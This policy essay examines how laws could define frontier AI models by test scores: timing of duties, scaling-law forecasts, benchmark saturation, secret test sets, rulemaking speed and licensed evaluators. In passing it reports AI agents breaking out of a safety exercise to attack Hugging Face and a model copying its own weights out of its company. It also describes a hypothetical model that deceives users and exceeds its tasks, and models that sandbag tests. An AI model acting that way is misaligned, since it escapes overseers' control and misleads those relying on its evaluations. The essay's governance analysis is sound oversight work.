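Capability tests require a trained model, but some duties have to start before one exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* concludes that capability-based definitions make it difficult to regulate how companies develop models, although a law can still apply between the end of training and release. How much it can achieve in that interval depends on the duty.

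### When compute and capability become known

Developers plan their compute in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell them to estimate a model's total training compute before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The guidelines treat the start of the pretraining run as the start of the model's lifecycle, which excludes earlier small experimental runs and includes anything the developer later does to the model.

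| Stage | Compute | Capability | Duty that should start | Can a test score start it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimate | Forecast only | Notice to the authorities | No |
| Pretraining | Running total | Scores of unfinished versions | Protection of the weights | Only a score from an unfinished version |
| Later training | Nearly final | Scores change with each round of training | Detailed tests for dangerous abilities | Yes, after cheap general tests |
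| Internal use | Final, unless training resumes | First full tests | Limits on what staff and AI agents may do with the model | Yes, if the tests come first |
| Release | Final, unless training resumes | Full tests, including outsiders' | Publishing results, reporting incidents | Yes |
| Later improvement | Grows with further training | Rises with new tools and training | New tests | Yes, if someone repeats the tests |

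Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations that lasts 100 days at a steady pace. The run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 on day 34, but the company can predict this from its plan and notify the Commission before day 1. A duty that depends on the finished model's score can't begin before day 100, and any further training delays it more.

Developers can't wait that long to protect the weights. Someone who steals them on day 80 gets most of the model and, with enough chips, can continue the training. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows companies to build up security in stages as a model's capabilities increase. It also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Both provisions depend on the abilities of a model that may still be in training, so the developer needs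 to estimate those abilities before it has a final score.

The law is least clear about internal use, such as when a company's staff use an unreleased model to write software or help train its successor. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps with the company's own research may fall outside that description. The Code goes further by allowing signatories to use a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable. But it requires a full risk assessment only by market release, so internal use may begin after lighter tests.

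Testing a model also means using it, and the test itself can cause harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a safety exercise, so containment has to be ready before the test that shows whether a model needs it.

A test score can trigger incident-reporting duties early enough for most harms. Under the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the company, which could happen before anyone has finished testing.

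### What a late test can still prevent

Suppose a company has finished training a model and plans to release it next month. The company then runs alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. After finding that the model often deceives users and goes beyond the tasks it was given, the company cancels the release.

The tests come early enough to keep the model from customers, but too late to protect its weights during training or to prevent harm from internal work that staff have already given it. A model that deceives people or exceeds its instructions can do harm inside a company as well as outside it. A legal duty based on the same tests could block the release, restrict further internal use and require better security from then on, but it could not cover training or earlier internal use.

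The problem in this example is also the model's conduct, not its ability. A capability trigger could require the company to run alignment tests, but a capability score alone would not show the problem.

### Predicting a score before training

Developers want to know what an expensive run will produce before they pay for it. The usual method is to train several small models the same way, plot their errors against compute on logarithmic scales, and extend the line. This works less well for test scores than for pretraining loss, partly because most public model families come in only three to five sizes.

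Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined about 100 public models from many families. They first reduced each model's results on simple benchmarks to a few capability scores, using the principal component analysis that Hobbhahn and colleagues later adopted for their EU formula. Three scores explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark results. Within one family, each score S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, C:

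S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

The numbers θ and ν describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability. Success on a harder task then follows an S-shaped curve, shown here for a single score:

Chance of success ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(βS + α)))

The values of β and α are the same for every family, so researchers can fit this curve to all the models at once.

Suppose a developer's models have a capability score of 2.0 at 10^23 operations and 3.5 at 10^24, so the line gives 5.0 at 10^25. If β is 1 and α is −4, the chance of success rises from 12% to 38% and then to 73%, and a law with a 70% cutoff would cover the largest model. But if the last tenfold increase in compute adds only 1.2 to the score instead of 1.5, the chance of success is 67%, and the law would not cover it.

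Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's performance on tasks that require a series of independent steps, using a curve fitted only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. The calculation also used GPT-4's own scores on simple benchmarks, so it could not have been done before OpenAI trained the model. The result still suggests that a regulator could replace some expensive tests with cheap ones. A forecast before training also requires knowing how compute relates to capability, and a new training method can change that relationship.

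Specific abilities are harder to predict than general ones. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. They examined five model families on twelve benchmarks, question by question. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability a model gave the right answer followed compute closely, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the right answer with the other options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring answers simply as right or wrong weakened the relation further.

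Test scores are hard to predict because a forecaster must predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change, as well as the probability of the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 4% and the most likely wrong answer 5%. A larger model gives them 8% and 9%. The right answer has become twice as likely, but the larger model still gets the question wrong.

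Averages over dozens of benchmarks show clearer trends, according to earlier work that Schaeffer and colleagues cite. Forecasts therefore work better for a trigger based on general capability than for one based on a particular danger, such as skill in virology. Hobbhahn and colleagues call prediction from scaling laws "still elusive", and their own formula needs a finished model.

### How accurate the forecasts have become

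Studies since then disagree about how regular the trends are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39% of cases. By contrast, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on twelve benchmarks followed a simple law across 130 experiments, as long as the amount of training text per parameter stayed fixed. The largest models in those experiments had 17 billion parameters and were trained on 350 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/280 of the EU threshold and 1/2,800 of the American one.

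Forecasts often fail on hard tests because small models score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) solved much of this problem by giving the models help, such as part of a worked solution, and measuring how scores changed with both compute and help. It then calculated what a larger model would score without help. On a set of school mathematics problems, a forecast from models trained with at most 10^20 operations came within 3 points of the 25.9% scored by a model trained with 10^23. A standard forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the new method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

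That is accurate enough for a regulator to know that a strong model is probably coming, but not to decide a case near the cutoff. The method also usually needs correct solutions to the test problems, and solutions to a test on biological weapons would be dangerous to write down.

Forecasts based on small models get worse as the gap in compute between those models and the target grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found them useful when the largest small model had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. For a run of 10^26 operations, the developer would need a trial model of about 10^24. Heim and Koessler put the cost of the full run at $70 million, so the trial model would cost about $700,000, which a company planning such a run can afford.

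The training that follows pretraining leaves a larger gap. Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models showed that models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) accounts for such differences by estimating the upper limit of what models with a given amount of pretraining compute achieve after later training. A safety law should use that kind of forecast rather than an average, because a developer may well reach the limit. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that researchers had not tested earlier forecasting methods on graduate-level science or olympiad programming, and a law on advanced models would need tests at least that hard.

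### Testing during the run

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can test them. The Code requires signatories to run light tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. Signatories choose and justify these points themselves, based for example on elapsed time, compute used or how many people have access. If a result is worrying, they must assess the model more deeply.

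The Code sets no interval between tests. Since capability rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, it makes sense to test each time compute has grown by a fixed percentage. The table below assumes a steady 100-day run of 10^26 operations that costs $70 million, with the first test after one day. Each round uses six benchmarks at $1,000 each, the upper limit that Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest. An unfinished model often follows instructions badly, so the last column adds a short fine-tuning run before each test that takes 1% of the compute used so far.

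| Test each time compute grows by | Tests | Longest gap | Cost of benchmarks | Cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 36 days | $42,000 | $0.9 million |
| 20% | 26 | 16 days | $156,000 | $4.0 million |

Developers can therefore afford to run cheap tests even at short intervals, and preparing each checkpoint properly costs much more than the tests themselves. These sums exclude staff time, the long reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, and studies with human volunteers, which nobody could repeat 26 times in one training run.

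A developer can forecast a model's performance between tests. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a program that predicts a model's later accuracy from its results so far. The program's mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve.

If a checkpoint shows a dangerous capability in testing, the developer has good reason to tighten security at once, while training continues. A negative result is much less conclusive, because later training may bring out the capability.

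### Duties based on what a developer expects

A law can also base a duty on expected capability, as SB 1047 did with the words "could reasonably be expected". Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 52*) requires notice within two weeks after a condition "is met or it becomes known that it will be met". The condition is that a model has high-impact capabilities, so a forecast that it will have them could in principle trigger the duty.

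Under the guidelines, only compute can trigger notice until the Commission adopts further rules on benchmarks. A developer who plans a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and expects to match the best models does not have to notify anyone, even though the finished model would belong in the regulated class. A developer above the compute threshold must report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to notify.

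A developer who notifies the Commission may already use predicted benchmark scores to argue that its model will not match the most capable models and should be released from the resulting duties. The developer has to prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission agrees but the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again. These conditions matter because an honest forecast can be far too low. In van Adrichem and colleagues' example, the standard method would have predicted about half the true score.

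Under the Code, developers divide each major risk into tiers, defined by measurable capabilities, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must include its assumptions and uncertainties. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, the developer must act before proceeding.

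Such forecasts can vary widely depending on which agents they assume. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., February 2025) predicted that at the start of 2026, general-purpose agents with little elicitation would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, the test of software repair, and the best agents would score 87%. If a tier began at 70%, a developer could use the lower figure to postpone its safeguards, and would have a reason to do so because extra security costs money.

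A legislature could rely less on forecasts by using test results from the developer's previous model. If that model reached a dangerous tier, the law could presume that a successor trained with at least as much compute will reach it too. Security duties would then apply from the start of the new training run, and the developer could have them lifted if tests of the finished model showed they were unnecessary. This would work for established companies, but it would miss a newcomer's first powerful model and the first model from any company to reach a new tier.

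## Replacing worn-out tests and keeping test questions secret

A test that separates models well when a legislature adopts it may be of little use to a regulator two years later. The best models improve until they all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation, and the questions leak into the text that developers use for training. A regulator can replace saturated tests and keep the new questions secret, but laws usually change slowly and in public.

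### How quickly tests wear out

ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-3 games, is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025. Eighteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got even less use out of its hardest hacking test. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards off, broke into it in every completed run. The institute's chief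 executive had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, had failed every attempt on the same network. A regulator tracking the success rate would have seen it jump from 0% to 100% between that model and September's GPT-6 Astra, with no intermediate score as a warning. The test can still separate the two models that pass it if testers also record time and cost. According to Constantin, GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

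METR has had similar trouble with its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was that wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. If a law had covered models with a time horizon of eight hours or more, nobody could have said with confidence whether Opus 4.6 qualified. METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

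New tests are also becoming more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), which a METR employee wrote in a personal capacity, estimates the cost of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task, to establish how long it takes, requires 50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks. The work takes so long that models may master the test before it is ready. The author expects that by mid-2027, if progress continues at this rate, no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. AI models can't yet take over test design. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on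 Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Deciding when a test is finished

A law that requires a regulator to replace saturated tests has to define saturation. Hobbhahn and colleagues would count a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, which is usually 100%. They would review the basket of tests every six months and remove any that are saturated. Of the four tests in their worked example, they considered HumanEval plausibly saturated by May 2025 and MMLU-Pro possibly close to it.

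The one-point rule is easy to apply but strict. ARC-AGI-2 would count as unsaturated today because the best score is 4.2 points below the ceiling. Faulty questions can also keep a worn-out test in use indefinitely. METR (2026) warns that a benchmark with broken or mislabelled tasks could saturate at 98%, so the top three models would never come within one point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues would let the regulator lower the ceiling to allow for such errors.

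Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a statistical definition instead. They ask whether the gap between the best model and the fifth-best is large compared with the uncertainty in their scores. If the two models score s₁ and s₅ on a test with n questions, the calculation is:

Uncertainty = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

Saturation = e^(−(gap ÷ uncertainty)²)

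A saturation score near 1 means the test no longer separates the leading models. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92% on a 400-question test. The gap is 3 points and the uncertainty is 7.8 points, so saturation is 0.86, which the study classes as high. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation.

The square root of n is the weak point for legal use because it treats 400 questions as if they were 20. Akhtar and colleagues chose it so that a few very large tests would not dominate the results. Using all 400 lowers the uncertainty in the example to 1.7 points and saturation to 0.05, which counts as low. When the researchers made the same switch for the 60 benchmarks, the ranking barely changed, but only 18% stayed in the same category. A developer could cite this to challenge almost any decision to retire a test. The one-point rule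 is probably better for a statute, provided the regulator can also retire a test early and give reasons.

Saturation harms some kinds of trigger more than others. If the law covers every model that scores above 50% on a test, the test still works when all the leading models score 98%, because they are clearly above the line. But a definition based on distance from the best models stops working. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, a model with full marks on all four tests scores 2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90, so the line could never rise above that figure, however much models improved. A saturated test also fails in a law with several tiers of duties, because it can't show which models have reached a higher tier.

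If the developer has withdrawn the reference model, the regulator can't run it on a replacement test to find where the old threshold falls on the new scale. A law could require developers to keep reference models available to the regulator for this purpose.

### How quickly the law can respond

American agencies generally have to propose a rule, take public comments, answer them and publish the final version, which takes effect at least 30 to 60 days later. If an agency had proposed a 50% cutoff on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 and taken eighteen months to finish the rule, the best score would have risen from 3% to 95.8% during that time. A federal rule that refers to an outside document adopts only the edition it names, so switching to a new version of a benchmark would require another rule.

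*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that an agency can move faster by skipping the waiting period or even the public comments for "good cause", for example when the usual procedure would be impracticable. The Commerce Department waived the waiting period in October 2023 for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also shorten the comment period for test updates or set a deadline for the final rule. A shorter process, however, gives outsiders less chance to point out that a proposed test is bad.

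Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission update benchmarks and indicators as well as the compute threshold. It must do so by delegated act, a binding rule made under powers that the European Parliament and the Council have delegated to it. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally opens a draft to public comment for four weeks. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Even an uncontested change is likely to take longer than the six months between Hobbhahn and colleagues' reviews.

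California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, including "frontier model". The Legislature would have to pass a bill to make any changes. An ordinary California bill takes effect the following January, so the first recommendation could change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. Under SB 53, the department should also favour simple definitions that developers can apply before training, which makes a switch to test scores unlikely. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

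| Procedure | Who decides | Likely time for one update |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and colleagues' proposal | The regulator, with advice from experts | Six months |
| US federal rule | An agency, often with White House review | Several months to several years |
| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Probably most of a year |
| SB 53 review | The California Legislature | About a year after the recommendation |

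### Why Loper Bright matters

An American agency that updates a test also has to persuade the courts that it had the power to do so. Until 2024, a doctrine called Chevron deference required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court may still find the agency's reading persuasive, but it now decides for itself what the statute means.

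*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had authorised the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", but its definition of the term left some cases unclear. In 2010 the department defined them as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable, so it upheld the definition. Today the department could still argue that the power to set standards implies a power to define the term. If that argument failed, the court would choose whichever definition fitted the statute better.

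"Advanced cyber capability" is at least as vague as "small". Suppose Congress tells an agency to set safeguards for models with such a capability but does not tell it to define the term. The agency tests models on a simulated network and applies the safeguards to any model that breaks in at least half the time. A developer whose model succeeds in 55% of attempts could argue that "advanced" means better than professional hackers. A judge would then have to decide what the term means, and might have to do so again each time the agency replaced the test.

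Congress can avoid most of this by expressly directing an agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. The wording still matters, because the power to update a measure may not include the power to replace it. An agency allowed only to change the cutoff on a named test could raise that cutoff from 50% to 90%, but might have to keep using the test after every serious model scores 99%.

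Giving an agency very broad power carries a different risk, which is that a court could strike down the statute. The Constitution requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it makes rules. This standard is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. But some commentators expect the Court to become stricter. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. A statute that told an agency to "regulate dangerous models" and choose any test it liked would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than one that described the dangerous abilities and the qualities of a good test.

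### Naming a test or naming a body

A legislature can name a test and a cutoff in the statute, or it can name a body to choose them. If the statute names the test, developers know exactly what applies to them, elected representatives have approved the choice, and the test is harder to challenge in court than an agency's rule. But if a statute had named ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, only another statute could replace that test. A designated body can act faster and employ specialists, but every change of test may bring some companies under the law and release others. Companies will lobby that body just as they lobby legislators.

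It would be better for the statute to describe the abilities that count and the qualities a test must have, and for a named body to choose the tests. The EU AI Act partly does this in Recital 111, which calls for benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. A recital guides how a law is interpreted but isn't binding by itself, so this standard would have more legal force in the Act's articles.

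The statute should also cover the case where the responsible body fails to act. SB 1047's final version kept the original compute threshold in force until the state agency set a new one. A law based on tests could likewise keep the old test valid until its replacement takes effect. Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark designers to set the conditions for retiring a benchmark at the outset. If the law included those conditions, a regulator could not keep an obsolete test merely because replacing it would be unpopular with companies the new test would cover.

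### Contamination and withheld questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers collect much of this data from the internet, where researchers publish benchmarks and discuss the answers, so it can happen without anyone intending it. The model may then remember an answer that it couldn't have worked out. If a fraction c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, while it could otherwise answer a fraction p, its score is:

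Score = c + (1 − c) × p

Suppose a model can answer 60% of a test's questions, but 20% of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right. It scores 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68%. If the legal threshold is 65%, the model falls under the law only because of the leak. SWE-Bench Verified, one of the tests in Hobbhahn and colleagues' basket, may already have this problem. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that scores on it increasingly reflect how much of the software projects behind the test was in a model's training data.

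A withheld test set, which the tester keeps secret from developers, makes contamination less likely and easier to detect. The model in the example would score about 60% on withheld questions of equal difficulty, against 68% on the public ones. With 500 questions in each set, the 8-point gap is about 2.6 times the statistical error, which is fairly strong evidence of a leak. With only 100 withheld questions, the gap is about 1.5 times the error and could easily be chance.

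Secrecy also makes sandbagging harder, because developers can't train a model to fail particular questions they have never seen. Keeping the questions secret therefore protects the public from strong models that fail on purpose, as well as developers of weak models who might otherwise become subject to the obligations by accident.

Keeping questions secret does not stop a test from wearing out. ARC Prize's official ARC-AGI-2 scores come from unpublished questions, and no model had encountered Zero Energy before the first attempts on it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though this is weak evidence because they had only four private ones. The likely explanation is that a developer can train a model on the same kind of puzzle without seeing the questions, and that better models would do well anyway.

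Test questions are also hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, where the developer could record them. The tester needs either a copy of the model to run elsewhere or an enforceable promise that the developer won't read or keep the questions. Without one of these, the regulator should assume that the developer knows a question after it has been used once.

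### Whether the law can depend on a secret test

People should be able to know the law that binds them. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made publicity one of eight requirements of law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagines a king who writes a legal code, keeps its contents a state secret, and decides cases by it. The king's subjects complain that they cannot know the rules. Fuller argues that publishing laws lets people plan their conduct, criticise the rules, and check whether officials follow them.

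European courts have enforced a version of this principle. In 2005, security staff in Vienna removed Gottfried Heinrich from an aircraft because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU had listed the forbidden items in an annex that it never published. The Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals.

In March 2024 the Court went further and annulled the Commission's refusal to release four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had requested the standards, and the Commission had turned them down to protect the commercial interests of the private bodies that write and sell them. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, its product is legally presumed to meet EU requirements. Because of this legal effect, the Court treated the standards as part of EU law and found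 an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

A benchmark could have a similar effect if a high score created a presumption that a model belongs in the regulated class. On the Court's reasoning, the description of the test and the cutoff should then be free for anyone to read. The case for publishing the questions is less clear, because the Court weighed access against commercial interests, whereas a regulator would keep questions secret so that the test kept working. EU rules on access to documents also protect inspections and public security, and the public-security exception applies even when the public interest in disclosure is strong. A regulator could probably use that exception to withhold questions about biological weapons.

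The best defence of secret questions is that they only measure a model's capabilities, while the rule itself is the published threshold. Students can likewise prepare for an exam from the syllabus and the pass mark without seeing the questions. This defence works only if the test's published description matches its questions. The ADeLe Team found that MMLU-Pro measures abilities missing from its description. If a regulator's secret test did the same, part of the rule would be secret.

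Whether the questions can stay secret also depends on who applies the test. If developers must work out for themselves whether the law covers them, they need the questions, which is why Hobbhahn and colleagues want public benchmarks for self-assessment. If the regulator runs the test, tells the developer the result and allows time to comply, the questions can stay secret without developers risking punishment for misjudging a score they couldn't calculate. Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest that the authority could hold hidden benchmarks and let developers run their models on them remotely.

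### Compromises between secrecy and publicity

The regulator can publish a full specification and withhold only the questions. The specification would cover the abilities tested, the range of difficulty, the number of questions, the test setup, the scoring and the cutoff. This gives developers most of what they need to plan. But outsiders can't find mistakes in questions they can't see, and mistakes are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including wrong answers and ambiguous wording, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they examined.

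A public practice set would let developers estimate their scores in advance if it were large enough and as hard as the real test. Suppose the cutoff is 70% and a model scores 66% on 100 practice questions. The usual 95% error range runs from about 57% to 75%, so the developer can't tell whether the law will cover the model. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 63% to 69%, and the developer can be fairly confident that the model won't be covered, though the official test will have its own error. Practice questions will leak into training data and inflate later practice scores. This could make a developer expect legal duties it won't have, which is safer than missing duties it does have.

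Publishing questions after use would let outside experts find errors in them, though the regulator would need a steady supply of new questions. Replacing the 50 long tasks in the METR employee's example every six months would cost more than $2 million a year just for the human comparisons. A government could afford that, and it is small next to Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million for a single large training run. Time is a bigger constraint than money, since Zero Energy took five months to prepare. Akhtar and colleagues advise rotating hidden questions, which might suggest publishing a fifth of them each year. That would reduce the work and leave enough old questions to keep scores comparable.

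The regulator could also test all the leading models at once on new questions and publish everything immediately after. A comment on *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* proposes this for unsolved mathematics problems, whose answers can't be in anyone's training data. This method would suit a law that compares models with the current best, but it would not give a fair score to a model released a month later.

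Some questions should never become public, such as those that test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A court or an independent expert with security clearance could review these questions and their answers in private to see whether they meet the specification. This keeps the check on officials that Fuller wanted, but developers and the public have to trust the reviewer. The reviewer should therefore publish how many questions were faulty and whether correcting them would have moved any model across the legal threshold.

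## Who does the testing, and who licenses the testers

A law that relies on test results must specify whose results count. The tester could be the developer, a government institute, or a private body with or without a government licence.

| Tester | Who pays | Access to the model | Who answers for errors | Could the result decide legal status? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer | Complete | The developer, if it misreports | A high score could; a low one needs checking |
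| Government institute | Taxpayers | By agreement in the UK and US, by legal power in the EU | The government, when a court reviews its decision | Yes, with enough staff and guaranteed access |
| Licensed private body | Usually the developer | Set by law | The body, mainly by losing its licence | Yes, if every body runs the same test and developers can't pick the tester |
| Unlicensed private body | The developer or donors | Set by contract | The body, through its contract and reputation | Only as evidence for an official to weigh |

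A developer knows its model best but gains from a low score. The FRONTIER Act would bar developers from making knowingly false statements in their transparency reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that tested half-heartedly and honestly reported the low score would probably not violate this rule.

Government institutes don't depend on testing fees, but they aren't always neutral. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes some US officials phasing out the government's use of Anthropic's models while others worked to expand it. Institutes can also lose access to models. Platformer reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to give the government early access to their models for review by the Commerce Department's CAISI, but the arrangement is voluntary, and a company near a legal threshold could leave it.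 In the EU, Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to evaluate it.

METR's access at Anthropic is the closest that any private evaluator has publicly described. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact sensitive findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic used that right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material.

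METR and Anthropic also interpreted the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a legal duty had depended on that threshold, someone with access to the unredacted evidence would have had to choose between the two interpretations.

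### Licensing under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). An earlier draft gave that job to CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

An applicant would file a plan describing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it intends to use, and how it will update them as models change. The plan must also explain how the applicant will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, and give the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

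The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over a finished report before the government sees it. If new capabilities made an earlier favourable finding invalid, the IVO would have seven days to say so. If it determined that poor safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model, initially for up to 45 days.

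The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan is materially misleading, if it seriously departs from the plan, or if it loses its independence or breaches its other duties. Obsolete methods are also a ground for revocation, but the Commerce Department would have to notice that a method no longer works. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run. An IVO that relied on models failing that test would have had to find a harder one or risk its licence.

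An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to make the recommended corrections. That gives an IVO a reason to report too many problems rather than too few. The bill's liability rules create the opposite incentive, because they seem to protect a wrongly lenient IVO from lawsuits more than a wrongly strict one. If a catastrophe follows, victims can sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so it does not seem to protect an IVO from a lawsuit by a developer that loses sales because of a mistaken finding.

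### What would let an IVO decide coverage

These findings would not determine whether the Act applies, because only developers that the Act already covers based on their compute, and that are in the top size tier, have to hire an IVO. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and escape that tier because it had no revenue yet.

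The IVO's duties also cover only models above 10^26 operations, which, according to Faisal, excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models. If an IVO working inside Anthropic concluded that one of the excluded models was dangerous, the 72-hour duty would not apply.

For test results to decide coverage, Congress would first have to add capability to the definition of a frontier model. King suggests that a model should also qualify if it scores high enough on any one of a set of benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses and updates. The law would also have to require some developers below the present threshold to have their models tested, starting at a lower threshold, because otherwise testers would never see the models that the change was meant to cover.

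The IVOs would also have to run a common test. Under the bill, each applicant proposes its own methods, which suits a judgment about safeguards but would let the same model fall inside the law at one IVO and outside it at another. The assessment would have to change too, because under the bill IVOs judge whether safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very capable model with excellent safeguards could pass, even though a capability trigger should cover it.

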